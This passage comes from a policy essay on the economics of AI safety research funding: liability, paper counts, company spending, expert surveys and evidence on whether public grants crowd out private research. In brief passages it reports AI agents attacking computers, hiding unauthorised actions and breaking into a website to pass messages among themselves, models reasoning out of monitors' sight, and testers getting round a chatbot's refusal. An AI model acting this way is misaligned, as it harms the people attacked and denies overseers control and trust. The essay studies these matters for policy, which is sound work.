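Real liability is less complete, because victims can't always trace the harm and a bankrupt company can't pay for all of it. Trout had expected bankruptcy to be the main problem, but concluded that the largest technology companies could easily survive a $20 billion bill, although many AI start-ups could not. His figures are from 2025, and the leading start-ups have grown a great deal since. He also doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. That is a guess about two people, but if he is right, they may care less about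 having to pay damages than about winning the race.

### Some safety research also speeds up capabilities

Reinforcement learning from human feedback made chatbots more polite and less likely to help with crimes. It also made them much more useful, which helps explain why companies spent so much on it. Blomquist and colleagues describe this overlap as a paradox. They list some safety work that developers can separate from capabilities, including incident procedures, shutdown mechanisms and tools for detecting harmful content. Other safety work, such as making models more reliable or finding ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, is hard to separate.

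The overlap weakens the case for public money because companies will fund research that improves their products, and because such research may bring dangerous capabilities closer. Suppose the overlap raises each company's gain in the example to 400 ln *X*, but faster progress turns the public's gain of 1,500 ln *X* into a loss of 1,600 ln *X*. The best amount to spend is then 400, which the companies would spend without a subsidy, so a subsidy would do harm. Companies also have a reason to describe ordinary product development as safety work, which critics call "safety-washing".

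### Which research companies are likely to neglect

The objections apply to some kinds of research much more than others.

| Kind of research | Do customers pay for it? | Does the company keep most of the benefit? | Could liability motivate it? | Does it speed up capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making products reliable | Yes | Largely | Yes | Often |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Indirectly | Partly | Weakly, because victims can't easily trace stolen models | Hardly |
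| Preventing misuse of a company's own model | Partly | Partly | Yes, if victims can trace the harm | Hardly |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | A little | No, once it publishes the method | Partly | Sometimes |
| Detecting deception by models | Partly | No, once it publishes the method | Partly | Sometimes |
| Controlling systems far more capable than today's | Hardly | No, once it publishes the method | Weakly, because the harm could exceed what any company owns | Often |

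The case for public funding is weakest for reliability research, because subsidies would probably pay for work that companies already do and might also make AI more capable.

Protecting model weights is harder to classify. A company has a strong reason to guard something that cost it billions of dollars, so it will do much of this work unprompted. But it has less reason to consider how thieves might harm others, so it may settle for security that is good enough for its own purposes.

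Tests for dangerous abilities and methods for detecting deception are better candidates for public funding. Other companies and governments can use them once someone publishes them, and many of the people these tools protect will never buy an AI product. But companies need some of these tools to understand their own models, so a grant could replace part of what they already spend.

Customers have the least reason to pay for research on controlling systems far more capable than today's, because nobody sells such systems yet. The most serious objection to expecting too little of this research is that it overlaps with work on capabilities, since a method for controlling a very powerful AI may be what makes it safe enough to sell. A company would then have a strong commercial motive to find one, though perhaps not until it was almost ready to sell the system.

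## How much safety research is done, and by whom

Nobody publishes a figure for the world's total spending on AI safety research. Researchers have instead counted papers, staff and grants, using different definitions of safety. One survey asked experts what additional funding would achieve.

### Counting papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, trained a model to identify AI safety articles in a database of academic research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2 percent of all AI research. The yearly number quadrupled over that period, but AI research overall also grew.

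Newer figures cover 2019 to 2024. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors, 21 percent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly a tenth of AI research, which implies a total of about 2 million AI articles. Safety's share is therefore a little under 3 percent. The rise from 2 percent may be real, but rounding and changes to the database could also explain it.

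ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that ETO had to write its own definition of safety research because the field has no accepted one. The definition it chose is very broad. The ten companies with the most articles in its database include Robert Bosch, which makes car parts, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Many of the articles are therefore probably about problems such as how reliably a car recognises a pedestrian. The database may also miss research that companies publish only on their own websites. Anthropic's *Research* page lists 50 posts from its alignment team alone.

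A narrower count gives a higher share. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers papers accepted by the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, separating safety from neighbouring subjects such as fairness and ordinary reliability. Safety papers rose from 9 (0.3 percent) in 2019 to 999 (8.3 percent) in 2026, when one of the three conferences had not yet met.

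The two shares differ partly because they are shares of different things. Safety makes up about 3 percent of ETO's 2 million AI articles, which include applied work such as a hospital team's study of using AI to read X-rays. It makes up about 8 percent of the papers accepted by leading machine-learning conferences, which focus on how to build AI and where the hospital team is unlikely to present its work.

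Paper counts can also understate safety research when a safety method succeeds and people stop seeing it as safety work. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback grew from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. By then, most people regarded the method as a normal part of building a chatbot rather than a safety topic. Leaving those papers out of a count makes safety's share of research look smaller.

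### Who writes the papers

Most of the recent growth in safety papers at the conferences has come from people outside the organisations that specialise in AI safety. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The true number is somewhat higher because the search missed some links. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51.

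Universities probably wrote most of the rest. This weakens the theoretical case for an actual shortage, since the economic models mostly describe what companies would do on their own. However, university researchers often can't study the internals of the most capable AI models, because companies don't release the weights.

### What frontier companies publish, and what they leave out

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked at what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024 and found 80 papers on how to develop AI without large-scale accidents or misuse. They sorted each paper into one topic. Of the 80, 39 percent were about making better use of human feedback, and 24 percent were about interpretability, which tries to work out how a model reasons from its internal workings. Another 13 percent were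 about making models robust to unusual inputs and attacks, and 11 percent were about testing for dangerous properties.

Some topics had almost no papers, but companies may have kept their research secret or may have been about to start. Delaney and colleagues therefore also asked whether each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. They identified three topics with few papers where they didn't expect companies' incentives to improve much:

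- **Multi-agent safety** (no papers) studies what can go wrong when AI systems interact. If several companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be unclear whom to blame, so no company has much reason to prevent it.
- **Model organisms of misalignment** (one paper) are models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave, much as biologists give mice a disease in order to study it. A company that does this may alarm the public, encourage regulation, and create evidence that it knew about a danger.
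- **Safety by design** (two papers) looks for new kinds of AI that are safer from the start, for instance because mathematicians can prove limits on what they will do. Such systems may be less capable than today's, at least at first.

Delaney and colleagues also found no papers on controlling models that may be working against their developers, but they didn't include this among the three. Google DeepMind has since endorsed such work.

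The conference count gives a rough update. Of its 2,328 safety papers, 45 are about multi-agent safety, 9 about control and 5 about model organisms. These topics were still rare in 2026, even with university researchers included. But the count assigns each paper to a single topic, so an experiment with a deliberately deceptive model could easily be listed among the 34 papers on scheming and deception instead of under model organisms. The mapping study also missed some relevant work, such as Google DeepMind's tests for cooperation between AI agents, because the papers didn't meet its search criteria.

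Companies can publish many safety papers without doing the work well. Delaney and colleagues note that a company has a reason to design safety tests that its own models will pass. They therefore think governments and philanthropists should fund safety tests no matter how many the companies produce.

Another gap is research on what happens once people are using AI. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4 percent of the company papers and 6 percent of the academic papers it reviewed dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, medical and financial uses, and hallucinations. The result is surprising for hallucinations, because Trout expected competition to produce plenty of research on them. Perhaps companies do the research but don't publish it, which makes sense when a method helps sell a product.

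That possibility affects every count of company papers. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety*, which compares the same three companies' publications, describes its measure as accurate but a doubtful proxy for what it is supposed to represent.

### People and money

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates, from a list of organisations, that the equivalent of 620 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025. An older model had predicted 484. The estimate of 620 is closer to a count of specialists. It can't include everyone who does some safety research, because the 999 conference papers of 2026 must have had several thousand authors, even allowing for people who wrote more than one.

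Staff numbers are also becoming a worse measure of how much research is done as AI does more of the work. One person with a large computing budget may now be able to run experiments that would have needed a team in 2024.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the conference papers, and the next most common philanthropic funder appears in 10. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, report that Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million on 21 areas of safety research after a call for proposals that closed in April 2025. It had earlier given $25 million for tests of how well AI agents do realistic tasks. If it lost interest in a topic, researchers might struggle to replace the money.

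Government budgets are similar in size. The UK set aside £100 million in 2023 for the body that became UK AISI, and its Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to AI with mathematical safety guarantees. The agency's programme addresses one of the three topics that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect, so the gap in company research is larger than the gap overall.

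Companies probably spend more than either group, but they disclose little. In September 2026 Anthropic released a snapshot of its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the company estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its computing for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July.

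The 6 percent figure covers one week at one company, Anthropic, which decided for itself what counted as safety. It also leaves out salaries. Safety's share of Anthropic's researchers could be much higher, because work such as reading transcripts of misbehaving agents needs many people and few chips compared with training a larger model. Safety's share of all Anthropic's computing is probably lower than 6 percent, because the company also needs chips to serve its customers.

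Anthropic's plan to go public has produced more financial information, though not necessarily about safety spending. US accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development costs, but not a separate figure for safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty doesn't commit it to any particular safety budget.

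In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic plays down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic has an obvious reason to do this when seeking investors, so the filing's wording is weak evidence of how much it will spend on safety. He also calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so if it does too little safety research, lack of cash isn't the reason.

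### Why a small ratio doesn't prove a shortage

Spending on AI as a whole is far larger than these budgets. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives one total for the company's computing commitments, while Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion, perhaps because the two totals include different contracts. The larger figure is about 20,000 times the size of Open Philanthropy's $40 million call.

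Most of that $800 billion will pay for chips, buildings and electricity over many years, much of it to run models for customers. Comparisons like this therefore don't prove that the world neglects AI safety, though people often present them as proof. Airlines also spend far more on fuel than anyone spends on air safety research, and that doesn't show that flying is dangerous.

The ratio of safety research to total spending can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. If a company doubles its data centres to serve twice as many customers, the ratio falls even if the company does as much safety research as before. The need for research may grow as more people use the models, but it needn't double, because one good method of detecting deception can protect every customer, whereas serving more customers requires more chips.

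Whether safety research gets enough money depends on how much harm another dollar would prevent. A share of 1 percent could be plenty if the best projects are already funded and the remaining ones are poor, while even 10 percent could be far too little if cheap and important projects are still waiting. In about a third of Jones's simulations, the best amount to spend was zero.

A high ratio wouldn't be very reassuring either. A company could reach 20 percent by reclassifying its work on reliability, without doing anything differently.

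### What experts would fund

In their survey, O'Brien and colleagues came closer to asking what another dollar of research funding would do. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Only 53 did, between December 2024 and March 2025. About half were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or for non-profits.

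Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an additional $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average ratings for the two statements, so the highest possible score was 25.

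The table lists the six highest-scoring areas, followed by two that experts thought important but hard to advance with $10 million. The number of ratings is in brackets.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
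| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Finding abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Protecting model weights and the keys to them | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 14.63 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

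The exact ranking means little because so few people rated most areas. One more rating of 3 for the importance of weapons tests would have dropped that area from second place to sixth. The results for monitoring agents and finding hidden abilities are more reliable. Monitoring also looks like a good choice in hindsight, given how long OpenAI took to notice the Medicare breach.

Respondents may also have favoured their own fields. O'Brien and colleagues recruited many of them by inviting researchers who had written leading papers in each area, and encouraged respondents to rate only areas where they had expertise. This is a reasonable way to get informed answers, but it means asking people whether their own subject is important and whether $10 million would help it. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check how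 many were rating work for which they might want a grant.

Different people also rated different areas, so a high score may mean that an area is promising or that it attracts optimists. Comparing the two ratings within one area avoids some of this problem. The people who rated access control thought it very important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. Researchers hoping for a grant of that size would have little reason to answer that way, although they might be hoping for a larger one. O'Brien and colleagues think such security work probably needs larger, multi-year programmes.

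One respondent worried that progress in the top-ranked area, predicting what larger models can do, would also help companies build more capable models. Companies therefore have their own reasons to pay for this research, so a government that funded it first might add little.

Even if the survey's answers were accurate, they couldn't show that an area is underfunded, because the questions didn't cover current spending or how far extra funding would reduce the risk. Spending $10 million to prevent a disaster that would do $10 billion in damage is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. "Significant, measurable advancements" could describe a reduction much larger or much smaller than this.

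### Anthropic's interpretability team turns to nearer problems

Interpretability was the second most common topic in the companies' papers, and Anthropic wrote most of the papers on it. For years, its interpretability team mainly wanted to explain completely how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards research that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

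Most of the reasons he gives are urgent. AI systems, including Anthropic's, have attacked real people's computers and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take, and someone has to find out why. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that only read text may miss more. The team now builds tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly, and Anthropic already uses some of them in its monitoring.

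Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues, describes it as a move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. Because both teams are concentrating on more immediate problems, a full understanding of neural networks may depend more on universities and non-profits.

Nelson's theory of basic research would predict this, since a company gets more from a working monitor than from a general theory that its competitors can read. Another possible explanation is that the method wasn't working. Lindsey says a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and a charity or a government might also have given up on the method for that reason. Anthropic's team is also continuing some basic science.

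Universities are also fairly well placed to continue the longer work. Interpretability is the largest safety topic at the three conferences, with 657 papers, and Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers can improve its methods without using the largest models. University researchers would find it harder to check whether an explanation that holds for a small model also holds for a frontier one.

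### Anthropic's attack on HAWK

In July 2026 Anthropic published a valuable piece of security research for free. It concerned HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or software update comes from the claimed sender. HAWK was designed to resist attacks by quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For example, halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 makes it about 18 billion billion times easier to break.

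The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to use. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had deployed it. If HAWK had become a standard, companies and governments might have spent years building it into their systems and then had to remove it.

The finding is a nearly pure public good, but a company supplied it. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page also lists a service that looks for flaws in open-source software at the maintainers' request.

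The theory of public goods predicts that companies will supply too little of them, not none, so one example doesn't refute it. The attack was also good advertising, because it showed customers and investors that the model could do something experts hadn't managed in two years. The $100,000 it cost, which excludes training the model and paying the researcher, is very little for a company of Anthropic's size. A company has less to gain from publishing an equally useful finding about a flaw in its own product.

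HAWK also shows that spending can be a poor measure of what research is worth. The project would barely appear in any budget, and a count of AI safety papers would probably leave it out because it was about cryptography. If models make more research this cheap, philanthropists with modest budgets could accomplish a lot, provided they have access to the models.

### What would settle the size of the gap

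The evidence of neglect is strongest for multi-agent safety. The mapping study found no company papers on it and gave a plausible reason for their absence. The topic accounts for only about 2 percent of safety papers at the conferences, yet the experts ranked every part of it in the top 30 of their 105 areas. The problem is already real. In May 2026, the OpenAI agents that broke into a German website used it to leave each other messages. But the company figures stop in July 2024, before companies were using large teams of agents, and companies may well have started work on multi-agent safety since then.

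There is less evidence about how much work companies do to secure model weights. Experts think this security is important and expensive, but a company that publishes its defences helps thieves, so a lack of papers is almost no guide to how much work companies do.

Economic theory suggests that the world spends too little on safety research overall, but nobody has measured by how much. Governments could find out some of what they need quite cheaply, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. A law could require each to report its spending, staff and computing for safety research by topic, in confidence if necessary. To prevent safety-washing, the government would have to define what counts as safety research and check the reports. Anthropic says it will let outside evaluators monitor measures such as how it divides its computing, so at least one company thinks such checks are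 practical.

Funders could also publish how many good proposals they reject for lack of money. If they already fund nearly all good proposals, the field needs more researchers before it needs larger grants. If they reject many, a funder could choose by lottery among proposals of similar quality and compare what the winners and losers achieve over the next few years. That would give a first estimate of what more funding achieves, but it would miss any effect on how much companies spend.

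## What studies of publicly funded research show

A shortage of safety research justifies public money only if the money adds research, and in the five-company example a grant of 50 added none. Economists have studied whether public funding displaces private research in this way in medicine, energy and defence. Funders rarely choose between good proposals by lottery, so the best studies use near-random differences in how much money companies or fields received.

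### Spillovers between companies

A company's research can help other companies by spreading knowledge they can use, but it can also hurt them by taking their customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated these effects among 705 American companies. They counted two companies as close in technology if they patented similar things, and as close in the market if they sold similar products. To check that research was the cause, they used changes in tax breaks, which altered research spending for reasons unrelated to new discoveries. They found that the benefits to other companies outweighed the harm, and that the return to society was at least twice the return to the company that paid for the research.

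Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with 1,985 companies and data up to 2015. They estimated the return to society at 57.7 percent (originally 55.0) and the company's own return at 13.6 percent (originally 20.7), a ratio of about four to one. In their formula, about three-quarters of the company's own return comes from winning business from rivals, which does little for society.

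The calculation covers only companies listed on the US stock market and assumes that they are all the same size and equally connected to each other. Because it includes research of every kind, it is good evidence for Arrow's general claim but not for a special shortage of safety research. A wide gap between the two returns also doesn't show that a grant would close it.

### Medical grants and private patents

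The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of research, scores grant applications and funds them in order of score until the money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good, so a field with more of its borderline applications above the cutoff gets extra money by chance.

In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues used these windfalls to study grants and patents from 1980 to 2012. An extra $10 million in a field's funding led drug and biotechnology companies to take out 2.7 more patents, roughly one for every two or three grants. Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, so counting only patents for the intended disease would have missed much of the effect.

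The economists counted private patents across each related field, including those that didn't build on NIH work. If government funding had led companies to abandon a field, the missing patents would have lowered the total, so the 2.7 is a net gain.

A patent isn't a treatment, though, and a few patents are worth far more than the rest. Azoulay and his colleagues chose patents because they could trace citations from a grant to a paper and from the paper to a patent. Connecting particular grants to lives saved would have required much stronger assumptions.

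### When grants replace private money

The best-known evidence of crowding out comes from the US Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which federal agencies reserve part of their research budgets for small companies. Companies that already do a lot of research win more of these grants, so simply comparing winners with other companies would count research that would have happened anyway as an effect of the grants. Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, corrected for this using the size of the agencies' grant budgets, which affected how many awards a company could win but not how inventive it was.

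In *The R&D Boondoggle*, Wallsten reports that each award, worth about $500,000, was associated with a fall of about $530,000 in the company's own research spending, which suggests complete crowding out. The estimate rests on only 81 observations, because only listed companies have to publish their research spending. Given the margin of error, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about $80,000 to $980,000. The study is decent evidence that some displacement occurred, but weak evidence of how much.

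Wallsten also gives a reason to expect displacement. The programme told officials to choose proposals with commercial potential, as a private investor would. Congress and its auditors then treated commercial success as proof that the programme worked, so officials risked looking like failures if they funded useful projects that nobody else would pay for. A government that judged safety grants by how quickly companies put the results into products could likewise end up paying for reliability research that companies would have done themselves.

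Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, found a much better result for small, early grants in the same programme. The US Department of Energy ranks its applicants, so Howell could compare companies that just won an award with ones that just missed. An early award, recently worth $150,000, roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), reports a rise from 10 to 19 percent. Winners also had more patents and revenue, and the effects were stronger for companies short of cash.

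The two economists disagree less than it seems, because Wallsten studied the programme's larger second-phase awards, and Howell also found that these had almost no measurable effect in energy. According to NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, almost 40 percent of first-phase winners never applied for the second phase, and weaker companies seem to have been more likely to apply.

One explanation for Howell's result is that investors treat an award as a mark of quality. If so, an award without money should help companies just as much. Santoleri et al. tested this in a similar European scheme, where some companies received a quality stamp but no money, and found that the stamp alone didn't improve their performance.

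Investors may have moved their money from the runner-up to the winner, and this is harder to rule out. If they did, the comparison would show a gain even though total investment hadn't changed. Cohen et al. (2026) report, somewhat reassuringly, that the department's awards can also stimulate innovation by other companies working on related technology.

Defence research gives the strongest evidence that public money can attract private money. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used data on industries in many rich countries and on individual French companies. Governments mostly change military budgets because of threats and politics, not because a particular industry is about to have good ideas, so predicted defence spending works roughly like a natural experiment. A 10 percent increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research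 by about 5 to 6 percent. But a company doing military research may spend its own money in the hope of selling weapons to the same government, and safety researchers have no comparable customer.

### Returns to the whole economy

Studies of one programme can miss benefits that appear elsewhere or much later. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) instead followed the whole American economy from 1948 to 2021. They read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress made 257 large changes to research budgets. They excluded 46 made in response to recessions, inflation or energy shocks, and examined what happened after the others.

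After Congress increased funding for non-defence research, productivity didn't change noticeably for several years. It then rose slowly, and the gain became clear only 8 to 15 years after the decision. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate a return of 140 to 210 percent, meaning roughly that an extra dollar's worth of public research raises output by $1.40 to $2.10 a year while it lasts. An earlier version of their paper gave 150 to 300 percent, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method.

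Much of the money went to NASA, particularly during the space race. When NASA funding is excluded, the estimated gain is about the same size but much less certain. The 74 years of quarterly figures contain only a few large surges in research funding, and other things were happening to the economy during each one.

Private research spending rose too, by at most 20 cents for each extra federal dollar, so federal money attracted a little private research and did not displace it. Defence money had a larger effect at first, raising private research by as much as 85 cents per dollar after about five years, but private research later fell below its original path by a similar amount. This suggests that some of the research Moretti and his colleagues count as extra may be work that companies would otherwise have done later.

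Fieldhouse and Mertens found no lasting productivity gain from defence research. Secrecy may be one reason, since it keeps other companies from building on the work. Some AI safety research has the same problem. A government would have to keep some results secret if it funded better ways to guard model weights or tests of whether AI can help build a biological weapon.

### Higher pay for the same scientists

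All these figures for private spending are in dollars, and a dollar buys less research if scientists' pay rises. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that most research spending is pay. The number of scientists responds little to higher wages, at least for some time, so when a government spends more, it partly raises the pay of people who were already doing research.

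Suppose a field spends its entire $100 million research budget on pay. The government adds 10 percent, and pay rises by 6 percent. The amount of work then rises by only about 4 percent (1.10/1.06). Measured at the old wages, the new grants buy $9.4 million of work, while the original $100 million buys $5.7 million less than before. An economist who studied only the grant winners would see the $9.4 million and miss the loss, which falls on everyone who employs these scientists without a grant. This is a form of crowding out that can happen without any company intending it.

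Goolsbee found this pattern in American wage data. Pay rose most in fields close to defence work, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, didn't get the increase. This makes it more likely that government spending caused it.

He concludes that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. Even a correction that large would leave most of the benefit in place. If the lowest return that Fieldhouse and Mertens report were 50 percent too high, the true figure would still be about 93 percent. Their estimate probably needs a smaller correction, because they measured productivity across the whole economy, which should already reflect any company research lost to higher wages.

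The supply of researchers also grows eventually. Fieldhouse and Mertens studied budget increases large enough to raise the government's stock of research by 1 percent. The number of researchers rose by up to 0.5 percent within three to eight years, and the number of new science and engineering doctorates rose by more than 1 percent after about ten. The number of researchers then fell back, probably because the funding did. Romer (2001) argues in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* that the United States subsidised companies' demand for scientists without considering whether universities would train more of them. In his view, training must be funded before or alongside projects.

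Pay can rise for reasons other than a scarcity of workers. Howell and Brown found in *Do Cash Windfalls Affect Wages?* that energy grants led the winning companies to hire more people and raise pay, but the raises went to existing employees, especially those who had been there longest. If the companies had been bidding for scarce scientists, new recruits should have gained too. The companies seem instead to have shared the windfall with their staff.

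### The supply of AI safety researchers

The problem Goolsbee raises could be severe in AI safety, where about 620 people worked full time on the technical side in 2025. A large new grant programme would have to hire many of its staff from among people with other good offers, often from AI companies. There seems to be no published estimate of how much safety researchers' pay rises when grants increase.

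However, a small field can recruit from a larger one, so its supply of researchers is less limited than the supply of scientists as a whole. If fewer than one in 100 of the other papers at the leading machine-learning conferences in 2026 had been about safety instead, there would have been 100 more safety papers. The shortage of people who can lead a project and supervise newcomers is probably harder to fix, because training an experienced researcher takes more than a year.

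Higher pay is also less wasteful in this field than in most. If a raise keeps a safety researcher from leaving to make models more capable, the public benefits even though the total number of researchers stays the same.

AI systems that do research loosen the constraint further. Anthropic's attack on HAWK, for example, needed only one researcher. Safety research uses too few chips to affect their price much, so spending on computing doesn't have Goolsbee's problem. If half the budget in the example went to computing, a 6 percent rise in pay would raise costs by only 3 percent, and 10 percent more money would buy almost 7 percent more work.

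But someone still has to choose the questions and check the answers, and people who do this well may become more expensive as AI does the rest. Checking is particularly hard in research on deception, because a model that might conceal its own faults can't be relied on to evaluate a test for concealed faults. AI companies can also use the same systems to speed up capabilities research, with far more computing power. So cheaper research may produce more safety work without helping it catch up with capabilities work.

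### What carries over to AI safety

The evidence on displacement probably carries over best, because displacement depends more on who receives the money than on what they study. A university laboratory or a new non-profit that can't pay for an experiment resembles Howell's energy start-ups. A frontier developer with billions of dollars in the bank is more like Wallsten's listed companies, and could easily accept a grant and move its own money elsewhere.

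Bloom and his colleagues found, however, that research by smaller companies benefited society less, because those companies worked in technological niches where few others could use the results. A government might therefore add the most research by funding small companies but get the largest spillovers by funding big ones. This is less of a problem for universities and non-profits that publish their methods, since a small group can write a paper that every frontier developer uses.

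Officials also have to decide how tightly to specify the research they fund. The US Air Force ran two kinds of competition for small companies at the same time, one with tightly specified topics and an open one that let companies propose their own ideas. Howell, Rathje and colleagues found in *Opening Up Military Innovation* that the open awards led to more adoption of new technology. That is a reason to leave the topic open for some safety funding, although companies may well propose topics they can sell.

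These studies measure patents, sales and productivity, so the size of the returns they find doesn't carry over to safety research, which aims to prevent harm. If the inventors of a method for detecting deception gave it away, it would produce no patents or sales, and national productivity figures wouldn't record a disaster it prevented. A precaution that slowed companies down might even count as a loss.

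The methods could still be useful. A funder that kept the scores of rejected proposals could compare projects just above and just below its cut-off, as Howell did, and check whether developers adopted the results or outside testers found that they worked. A quarter-century ago, Wallsten asked agencies to release this information about unsuccessful applicants.

Timing is a more awkward difference. If very powerful AI arrives within ten years, as many of the economists who signed the July statement think possible, benefits that took 8 to 15 years to appear would come too late for the most dangerous period. Some safety research produces benefits much sooner, as HAWK did, but training new doctoral students does not.

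Medical researchers also depend less on any one company than AI safety researchers do. A biologist with an NIH grant can order mice and chemicals from several suppliers, and doesn't need a drug company's permission to study a disease. The most relevant experiments in AI safety need the newest models, which private companies hold, and sometimes more computing power than a university can afford. A larger grant can pay for the computing, but it can't make a company give access to its models. The government could pay the company to run the experiment, but public money is most likely to replace private money in that case.

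## Public programmes that exist and forms a government role could take

Government testers can sometimes study models that university researchers can't get. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June that UK AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. UK AISI has no legal right to this access, which companies grant voluntarily and can withdraw.

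### UK AISI and the Alignment Project

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts a temporary loan, which raises the budget to $15 million, just over one-sixth of UK AISI's. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI gets $80 million to $90 million a year. In October the British government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

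The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff. Many of them used to work for AI companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts there trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm.

UK AISI has influenced the British government. In April, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned companies in their *Open Letter to Businesses on AI Cyber Threats* that AI models were learning to do work that had required highly skilled criminals. The law firm Wiggin reports that the ministers cited UK AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, and told companies how to protect themselves. The letter was a mild response, though, and companies were free to ignore it.

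Its effect on AI developers is harder to measure. Transformer reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. Developers can fix weaknesses they hear about before release, but there seems to be no published count of how many the companies fixed, or how many their own testers would have found anyway.

In July a new government decided to disband the institute's parent department. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, expected the reorganisation to take 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI" (Computer Weekly). Parliament has also had trouble supervising the institute. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

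UK AISI funds outside research mainly through the Alignment Project, which supports work on making AI systems pursue the goals people give them. Narayan (2026), the UK's AI minister, describes it in *Artificial Intelligence* as a consortium that will distribute up to £27 million. Its partners include other governments, charities and AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. It made its first grants in early 2026, so there are few results to judge it by yet.

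### CAISI

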